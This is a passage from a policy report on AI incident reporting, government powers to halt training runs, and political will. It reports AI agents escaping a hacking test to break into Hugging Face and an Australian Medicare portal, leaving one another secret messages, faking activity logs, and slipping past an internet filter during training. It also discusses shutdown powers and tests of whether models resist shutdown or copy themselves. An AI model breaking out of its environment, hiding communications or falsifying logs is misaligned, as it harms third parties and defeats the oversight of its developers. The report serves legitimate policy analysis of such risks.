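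It is also unclear which companies SB 53 covers, because most AI companies don't publish how much computation they use. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the law's compute threshold as of January 2026, and only OpenAI was publicly known to have enough revenue for the full set of duties to apply.

### The break-ins of 2026

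| | Hugging Face | Australia's Medicare portal | Three outside organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, by 12 August | Anthropic, in late July |
| How the state learned | OpenAI's announcement, in the week of 20 July | OpenAI's email, 10 September | Anthropic's announcement, 30 July |
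| AI rule that required a report | None in California; lawyers dispute whether the EU's applied | None | None in California; lawyers dispute whether the EU's applied |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack itself, and made it public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. It told the European Commission before announcing this publicly, but California found out from the announcement.

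On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. He acknowledged that the state had learned of this summer's incidents through voluntary disclosure, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). His office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for ordinary hacking, which other laws cover, but these break-ins had no human attacker, and loss of control is one of the risks SB 53 names.

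The state may also have decided too early. SB 53's clause on deception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no one is injured, when the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It makes an exception for tests designed to provoke such deception. Later in August, outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The exception might not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

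OpenAI could probably have given an earlier warning. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Snow said the company had seen similar misbehaviour in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the cause in time. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. Outsiders therefore can't tell how alarming a report in May would have been.

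After the attack, the Office of Emergency Services briefed developers on their duties and began writing procedures for handling such reports. The Attorney General opened an investigation. On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations came on 18 November, four months after the attack, and included wider incident reporting, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would still have to pass the proposal.

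The Australian case has the best public record. The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* assembled them into a timeline. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent got into the portal behind Medicare's public statistics and read non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records. The delay that followed had three parts:

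- OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice. It found the case in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs.
- It then took at least another 29 days to tell the government. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that OpenAI puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for publication.
- The Australian government took nine more days to inform the Prime Minister's office and its own AI Safety Institute.

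The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took the portal offline on 15 September, after confirming the vulnerability and rating the incident "low" in impact. On 19 September an aide to the responsible minister asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. It had not, and the aide advised doing so soon "as we will get asked when they were advised".

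KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and that an inquiry is examining whether OpenAI committed an offence and why Australian security agencies had not noticed the intrusion. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

A reporting deadline would have helped only a little. If the EU Code's five-day limit had started on 12 August, the email would have arrived by 17 August, 24 days sooner. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have arrived 14 days sooner. Neither limit would have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed, which was about two-thirds of the 84-day delay.

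A duty to monitor might have led to a warning in time. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI has called for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security. Without such a duty, reporting deadlines can give companies a reason not to look for incidents, because they don't have to report the ones they never discover.

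Anthropic found its own cases only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs after the disclosure. It found three cases in which someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet and models had entered real organisations' systems as if they were part of the exercise. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic halted the testing and told the organisations.

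Under voluntary disclosure, each company chooses what to reveal. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Casper and colleagues note that after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

### Staff who know first

An employee may know about a danger months before the company reports it. In 2024, however, journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to cancel departing employees' vested shares unless they signed agreements not to criticise it, and the company then dropped the practice. California's general whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the law, but much of what could go wrong at a frontier developer isn't illegal.

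SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. Once an employee shows that retaliation probably happened, the company must prove it had legitimate reasons for its conduct, and a court can make it pay the employee's legal fees.

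However, the protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). Late amendments removed contractors, according to the Assembly analysis, and also weakened safeguards critics had sought, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who trains agents and notices something odd in a log might therefore have no protection under SB 53. Even a safety researcher would have had to judge whether the irregularities in May amounted to a specific and substantial danger.

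Europe's protection for whistleblowers is broader. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. But most staff of the leading developers work in America, and the European rules give them little help against an American employer.

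More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, so many are willing to express a general worry in public. Reporting a particular incident is riskier because it can reveal an employer's secrets. No protected disclosure is publicly known to have exposed any of the break-ins, though some disclosures may have been made in confidence.

### Near misses in aviation

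On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Some weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, created a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe unsafe situations in their own words. NASA removes anything that would identify them, sends out alerts about urgent hazards, and publishes the rest in a searchable database. It has received more than two million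 reports.

People report partly because reporting protects them. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

Evidence that the scheme saves lives is indirect. American airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but airlines also fitted better equipment. After the TWA crash the FAA ordered devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, which probably prevented many similar crashes. The reports can't be used to measure a trend, because nobody knows what share of near misses people report. In many documented cases, however, a report led someone to correct a confusing chart or a faulty procedure.

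AI companies have many near misses like the United crew's. One example is an agent that gets around a block but reaches nothing important, and OpenAI's irregular activity in May was perhaps another. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report either. The law has an equivalent of aviation's crash investigations but not of its system for collecting warnings.

A near-miss reporting scheme would be harder to run for AI than for aviation. A pilot's report reveals one person's error, while an AI developer's report may reveal a commercial secret or a flaw in its best product. Removing names would also hide very little, because there are so few frontier developers. For example, anyone who read that a 2026 agent had broken out of a hacking test could guess the company.

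### A reader who can act

Reports prevent harm only if someone with authority acts on them. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators soon found 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. In 85 of those cases the aircraft were far closer. The FAA had access to this information but had not moved the helicopter route.

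Even the best reporting system in any industry can fail at the last step. Australia's nine-day delay was a smaller failure of the same kind. California's Office of Emergency Services had a secure portal for reports before the summer, but in August it was still writing procedures for handling serious ones.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, distinguishes discovering a risk from acting on it. He proposes that developers, outside testers and researchers send a government clearinghouse reports of dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's behaviour. The clearinghouse would rank the reports by severity and pass them to specialist groups that had agreed on responses in advance, such as cutting a model off from a network. It would also look for problems shared by several companies, such as a trick that defeats one company's model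 and also works on its rivals'.

The system is still a design. Mehta wants to begin with a voluntary trial, since neither American agency he suggests has a mandate to require such reports. One of them, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would receive the reports. It also administers export controls, which the department used in June against two of Anthropic's models. If AI companies are like aircraft pilots, they will be reluctant to report their own problems to a body that can punish them. A body with no enforcement powers might receive more reports, but it would need a way to quickly alert someone who could act.

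Companies may also write their disclosures mainly to avoid liability. Published safety frameworks already tend to be too vague to test, and lawyers have good reasons to keep them vague. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A fixed form with required fields would leave less room for vagueness, and independent auditors could compare its contents with the company's internal records. Legal caution also does some good, because a company that faces penalties for false statements will check its claims more carefully than one writing a blog post.

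Reports can also expose sensitive details. A description of how an agent got into a system may teach a criminal to do the same, and Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. To limit this risk, security researchers tell the affected organisation first and publish after it has fixed the flaw. SB 53 similarly keeps incident reports out of public records and requires officials to weigh security risks before passing them on. But too much secrecy can keep other companies from learning of a threat. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack only to a government office that kept it confidential, Anthropic might not have searched its logs in July.

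### Does transparency lower risk by itself?

Disclosure alone can sometimes change behaviour, but the best-known example is weak evidence of this. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by about 20 per cent. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues showed that neighbouring counties without the grades had seen the same fall, after a large salmonella outbreak ended. Even if the original finding had held up, the grades would have worked because diners could eat elsewhere, whereas people can't avoid an AI catastrophe by choosing another supplier.

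Disclosure can therefore lower catastrophic risk mainly through what others do with the information. In 2026 the quickest responses came from organisations that could fix their own systems. Anthropic checked its logs within days, and Services Australia closed its portal. These responses dealt with particular faults but did not stop other developers from running hacking tests with a route to the internet, and no government that received the news could quickly require them to stop.

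*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better laws. Several of its contributors have since joined AI companies or the state office that administers the law. The summer's disclosures give the argument some support, since they led California to propose stricter rules. But the main evidence came from outside SB 53's reporting system, and the law itself will produce little. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first yearly report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report has to cover only incidents that met the threshold, so it could omit every break-in described here.

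## Could a government stop a dangerous training run?

The US government could probably stop a training run at an American laboratory within days, even though Congress has passed no law for that purpose. Officials would have to know that the run was under way, have legal authority over it and be able to make the developer obey. They would then have to maintain the halt while developers elsewhere carried on. In June 2026 the government got two leading models taken offline on the day it asked. No government has yet held back a developer for long while foreign rivals caught up.

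### Finding out about a run

A data centre big enough for a frontier training run is hard to hide. It may hold 100,000 specialised chips, which together draw more than 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Evidence of it appears in satellite pictures, electricity contracts and chip makers' order books. But this evidence doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and officials who want to know usually have to ask the company.

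Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, companies had to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones, and about very large computing clusters. That duty ended when President Trump revoked the order. The 2026 voluntary framework covers models that are nearly ready for release, and California's SB 53 requires a report on a new model only when the developer releases it.

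The EU has stronger rules on paper. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the Commission should often hear of a run before it ends. It is doubtful whether the duty covers a model that the developer never means to sell in Europe.

Officials also need to know whether the run is dangerous. Barnett points out that nobody knows exactly what a system will be able to do before its developer trains it. A regulator would have to rely on tests of checkpoints, the copies of an unfinished model that developers save during training, and the developer holds those too. He recommends that governments require reports now on capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, before deciding whether to restrain anyone.

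### Legal authority

Most existing powers apply to the sale or use of a model. The proposals that would clearly cover training are not law.

| Power or proposal | What could set it off | Could it stop training? | Could it stop use inside the company? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A breach, or serious concern about a systemic risk | Not expressly | Doubtful | In force; the Commission has announced no use of it |
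| US export-control letters | A finding that foreign access endangers national security | Only by shutting out foreign staff | Only by shutting out foreign staff | Used in June 2026; a customer has sued |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | An incident outside testing, such as a sabotaged shutdown or ten deaths | No | Only for models the company also offers to others | In a House committee |
| California's proposal | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Yes, according to press accounts | Probably | Recommendation to the legislature |
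| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Training with 10²⁵ operations or more; no incident needed | Yes | Partly | In committee in both chambers |
| China's administrative powers | Breach of the rules on public services, or a threat to security or public order | Not expressly, though officials could probably insist | Not expressly, though officials could probably insist | In force |

The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model only in the European market. If the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can also ask the provider for measures to reduce that risk, which could arguably include changes to training. But an American company willing to give up its European customers could finish a run in Texas whatever the Commission decided.

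Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require some AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. It would cover companies that offer others a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year.

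After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the developer to do any of these things. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would not get access to the developer's servers, so the developer would carry out the order itself. It would also have to preserve the weights and operating records, and officials would check that it had obeyed. The bill lists no power over training, so a developer could shut down its commercial model as ordered and continue training the successor.

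The bill would also probably not have covered the event that prompted it. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, so a government lawyer could argue that the break-in was not part of red-teaming. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and one of the two models was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends.

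California's proposal comes from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately, and the order would apply during court review. The developer could ask the court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

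*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes a California proposal under which developers would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, including ways to stop training runs and disable autonomous agents. Independent bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The state would step in only when the danger was grave and the company could not or would not act.

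Officials could also limit the computing power that a company devotes to automated AI research, in which AI systems develop other AI systems. Rules on release don't cover such research while it stays inside the company. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, intends to work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law, but Congress might interfere. As introduced by two House members, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits, although a later outline would keep state laws that protect people better.

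The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would stop all training, modification and fine-tuning of systems at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could later order a system disconnected or disabled. Like the EU's identical threshold, this one would at first cover many models that nobody considers catastrophic, though the department could adjust it every year.

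China's generative AI measures let regulators suspend a public service whose provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem. Its Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on network communications in a region during a major security incident, if the State Council approves. Neither mentions training, but Chinese regulators often tell companies informally what to do, and large companies seldom refuse. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told leading technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. Officials who can tell a company which chips to buy could probably tell it to stop using its chips for a particular training run. There is no public case of them doing so because a model was dangerous.

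### The export controls of June 2026

The only American halt so far used export control law, which was written for a different problem. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

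Mayer Brown reports that the letter followed a warning to senior officials from another American company, which said researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders can't settle the matter because the government did not publish the letter.

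The company got its models back in stages:

- On 26 June, Commerce let selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5. In a letter that Fortune (2026) quoted, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress".
- On 30 June, Commerce relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the next day. The model had been offline for about 18 days.

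In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

The episode shows that a government can enforce an order covering models that run on a developer's own servers. A company with its headquarters, staff and bank accounts in the United States obeyed within hours, although it thought the order mistaken. The government did not have to seize anything or send anyone to a data centre. If a developer refused, officials could turn to the cloud company that owned the machines or to the electricity supplier.

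The legal basis is weaker. Commerce has regularly sent "is-informed" letters, which tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, but mostly to keep semiconductors and the equipment for making them from specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Mayer Brown says the order was new in treating the model itself as controlled technology and remote use of the model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export, and a bill to give it authority over remote access is still before Congress.

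An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeds the Commerce Department's authority. Such cases are hard to win because the export-control statute exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

Export controls could also hinder training indirectly. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, a foreign employee's work on AI infrastructure could require a licence. A developer with many foreign researchers would then have trouble continuing a run, but its American staff could carry on, so a letter like this would slow a determined company without stopping it. The letter is also meant to keep capabilities from foreigners, and it would do little about a model that escapes its developer's control in California.

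### The companies' own pauses

Both leading American developers paused some of their work after the break-ins of summer 2026. The public knows about these pauses mainly from the companies' own accounts.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on a frontier model | Until 28 August |
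| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and the riskier reinforcement-learning exercises | Several weeks for the exercises |
| OpenAI, announced by 25 September | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |

Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and its developer rewards success. The August dates come from Axios and OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, and the dates for Anthropic come from its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

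OpenAI's September pause is the most informative case because it began with a run already under way. According to the Press Trust of India, on 20 September an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and announced the wider pause within five days. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

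So a developer can stop a frontier run in progress and accept the commercial cost for at least a few weeks. The implications for a government order are less clear, because the companies chose what to stop, when to stop and what counted as safe enough to resume, and they knew where every run was. An official enforcing a halt on an unwilling company would have to check that it had not moved the run to another cluster or renamed the run.

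The pauses were also narrow. OpenAI's August pause covered only the training that prepares models for release, and Anthropic's covered particular kinds of exercise. A pause that allows most research to continue burdens a company much less than a general halt would, so these cases don't show that a company would put up with a general halt for a year.

### Why training is easier to stop than use

Stopping a training run is technically routine. In 2024 Meta reported that training of its largest Llama 3 model was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, mostly by unexpected faults. Engineers restart from the latest checkpoint, so a halt loses little work and a mistaken one is easy to undo. Nobody outside the company depends on an unfinished model. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 of them idle would cost $4.8 million a day, and the company could reduce that loss by using them to serve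 customers.

Stopping the use of a finished model is harder in almost every way than stopping a training run. Hospitals, banks or power companies may rely on the model, so the Kill Switch bill would have officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure and a switch to backup systems. A few chips are enough to run it, so it may also be running in places the developer doesn't control. To stop a training run, a government has to watch a few very large buildings, but to stop every copy of a model, it might have to watch every small cluster in the world. California's report acknowledges that models already on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

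Halting a run does not remove the danger if the model is already dangerous. Its checkpoints are on many chips, and Barnett calls verifiably deleting weights an unsolved problem. A government that stopped a run late would have to guard the checkpoints and monitor the developer for as long as copies might exist. The Kill Switch bill would require companies to preserve the weights after an order, which would help investigators but also leave the weights at risk of theft.

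The line between training and use is also becoming less clear. Models now perform better when developers let them work longer on a problem, so some dangerous abilities may appear only when a finished model runs on a lot of hardware. Models that can do AI research could bring rapid progress without any giant training run. In reinforcement learning, unfinished models already use tools, and in September an OpenAI model got past a filter during a training run. A law that defined training as a process that ends before the model takes any actions would already be out of date.

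### How the option could disappear

In an August 2026 paper, Barnett examines what would leave governments unable to restrain AI development even if they agreed that they should. He starts from a plan in which states ban training above a set amount of computation. To enforce the ban, they would move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track every new chip, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and let one another check compliance. He then looks for developments that would make this plan fail.

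Chips could spread too widely to track. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast. A state that expected a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand. Barnett worries about the absolute number of untracked chips, because a hidden stock large enough for one dangerous run would defeat the plan even if it were a tiny share of the world's total.

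Training could also need less hardware. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites, the same job would take about 11,000 chips after two years and about 1,200 after four. At his highest estimate, sixtyfold, it would take about 28 chips after two years. The fast rate may not last, but even the slow rate would soon bring the run within reach of organisations that no one is watching. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, though each cut would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection. Techniques for spreading one run across several distant clusters would also make a run harder to stop, since each cluster might be small enough to be legal.

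In the remaining case, a company builds the dangerous model before governments act. Barnett defines such models broadly, to include any that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop one that could, or be modified to do either. Once such a model existed, officials would have to control the running of models as well as monitor training.

He sorts these developments by whether governments could reverse them. He rates cheaper training methods and the existence of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of chips as difficult to reverse. Several political obstacles, such as lobbying by AI companies and a state's refusal of foreign inspections, are reversible. A government that waited for the politics to improve could therefore lose the technical means to stop a dangerous training run.

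Barnett's institute has long argued for stopping the development of advanced AI. His argument is weaker because, as he largely admits, he can't say how many untracked chips would be too many or how capable a model would have to be. Without such numbers, someone could have made the same case for urgency three years ago and could make it again in three years. The underlying trends are well documented, though, and several of his recommendations cost little.

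The cheapest option is to track chips. Governments could record new chips as they leave the few factories that make them, which is much easier than finding chips already sold. Future chips could contain a tamper-resistant mechanism that reports their location and disables them if that location can't be verified. Barnett also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and instead offering them remote access to chips in large data centres. This would keep the hardware in a few places that inspectors could visit, but would also give more power to a handful of cloud companies, some of which are frontier developers.

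### Keeping a halt in place

A state that stopped only its own developers would mostly be giving the lead to someone else. It would lose little if the halt lasted two weeks, as OpenAI's did in August, but could lose a lot if it lasted a year. Barnett estimates that governments would also need to restrict research to restrain progress for more than a few months, because better methods would keep weakening any limit on computation. Preventing people from developing ideas about efficient training would be far more intrusive than having the police stop a run at a known address. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work.

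Rivals would also need proof of each other's restraint. Satellite images, electricity records and chip sales records could reveal a large hidden data centre, but not what was happening inside a known one. States would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into military sites. As a last resort, a state could switch off its AI chips and let its rivals confirm that the chips had no power. This would be fairly easy to check, but the state would lose the economic benefits of existing models, which it would keep under a ban on new training alone.

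Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But inspectors could not count copies of an AI model the way they count missiles, so a treaty on AI would work best if states signed it before anyone had trained the model they feared.

### The case against broad powers, and possible limits

Critics of halt powers doubt that officials would use them well. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that it was very unlikely the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also expects companies to settle for meeting the government's requirements, which would give "a sort of false baseline of safety". His point about speed is right for an attack that lasts hours. The attack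 on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The point is weaker against halting a training run, which takes weeks or months.

Vague triggers are a more serious problem. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch bill, for example, defines loss of control to include any case, outside testing, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A customer-service agent that found an unapproved way to close complaints would qualify even if it harmed nobody. The bill requires a proportionate response but leaves the Secretary to judge what is proportionate.

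The Cato Institute argues that without published criteria or reasons, a president could punish a company because he disliked its model's answers. Just Security notes that some observers suspected a similar motive in June, because the Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but secrecy makes it impossible to rule out.

Officials are likely to make errors even if they act in good faith. In June, a private warning from one company led the government to cut off users' access to another company's product. If such a warning is enough, a competitor's tip can trigger a shutdown, and companies may become less willing to tell officials about weaknesses in their own models. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases. It still wanted the government to be able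 to block unsafe deployments, provided a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

Another Cato Institute article proposes limits for state governors' emergency powers, and most of them would suit a halt on training:

- Officials act only on objective findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved.
- The order lapses unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days.
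- It expires after a fixed time, and each renewal needs a new vote and new evidence.
- The law lists which emergency tools apply to AI and excludes the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

Many state laws let governors take property or suspend regulations during any "man-made" disaster, so these emergency powers could apply to AI even if no statute mentions it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several states limited such powers only after governors had used them. In 2021, for instance, Pennsylvania voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

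A requirement for objective findings could be too strict. In March 2019 the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after satellite data suggested that its two crashes were similar, long before investigators had established the cause. The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. If the regulator had needed proof of the cause, the MAX would have kept flying. A law on AI could allow a short halt on reasonable evidence of danger and require much stronger evidence to extend it.

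Automatic expiry is also riskier for an order halting an AI training run than for a curfew. If the legislature deadlocked, a run that experts considered dangerous would resume by default, and nobody could undo the result. A court could decide faster than a legislature, and it would have less reason to care whether the president liked the company.

| Safeguard | AI Kill Switch Act | California's proposal |
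|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence | State officials |
| Order applies during an appeal | Yes | Yes, unless a court suspends it |
| Review | Homeland Security within five days if the company asks within 48 hours; a federal appeals court if the company petitions within 60 days | A court |
| When the order ends | No set date | When the imminent danger has passed |
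| Afterwards | Report to Congress | The Office of Emergency Services investigates and updates its safety guidance |

Under the federal bill, if Homeland Security does not respond within five days, that counts as a refusal, and the appeals court has no deadline for its ruling. A company that had done nothing wrong could therefore stay shut down for months. An expiry date on the shutdown and a deadline for the court would fix most of this problem without weakening the government's power to act in the first hours.

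## How much depends on political will?

A government with good tests, a competent regulator and the power to halt a model still needs leaders who will use them. Leaders' willingness matters most where one person can change the policy. The US president reversed federal AI policy in January 2025 and partly reversed it again in June 2026, without a vote in Congress either time. By contrast, the EU needed eight months of lawmaking to postpone one set of duties.

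### What counts as political will

People often say that a policy failed for lack of political will when their only evidence is that it failed. In *Defining Political Will* (2010), Lori Ann Post, Amber Raile and Eric Raile tried to avoid this circular reasoning by looking at whether enough decision makers are committed to a particular solution to a particular problem. For this report, that problem has to be catastrophic risk from AI, because a government can be very determined to win the AI market and have no interest in restraining anyone.

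Outsiders can look for will of this kind before any catastrophe happens:

- The government spends its own money on the problem.
- It uses its powers when that costs it something, such as growth, campaign donations or the goodwill of a leading company.
- Its commitments survive a new leader, a falling market or a rival's advance.

Speeches and summit signatures are weak evidence of political will, because a government that intends to do nothing can produce them just as easily. In July 2024 the new British government promised, in the King's Speech, to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models. A year later it had introduced no bill, but it had kept funding the AI institute that its Conservative predecessor founded. The funding is better evidence of British will than the promise, though the institute cannot block a model's release and so provokes little opposition.

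### Why competition weakens it

A leader who would accept the drawbacks of caution may still reject it if a rival would benefit. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.

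The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after any disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own, and that all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level, *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than losing, where *e* is enmity. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, they choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A higher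 μ means more safety, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

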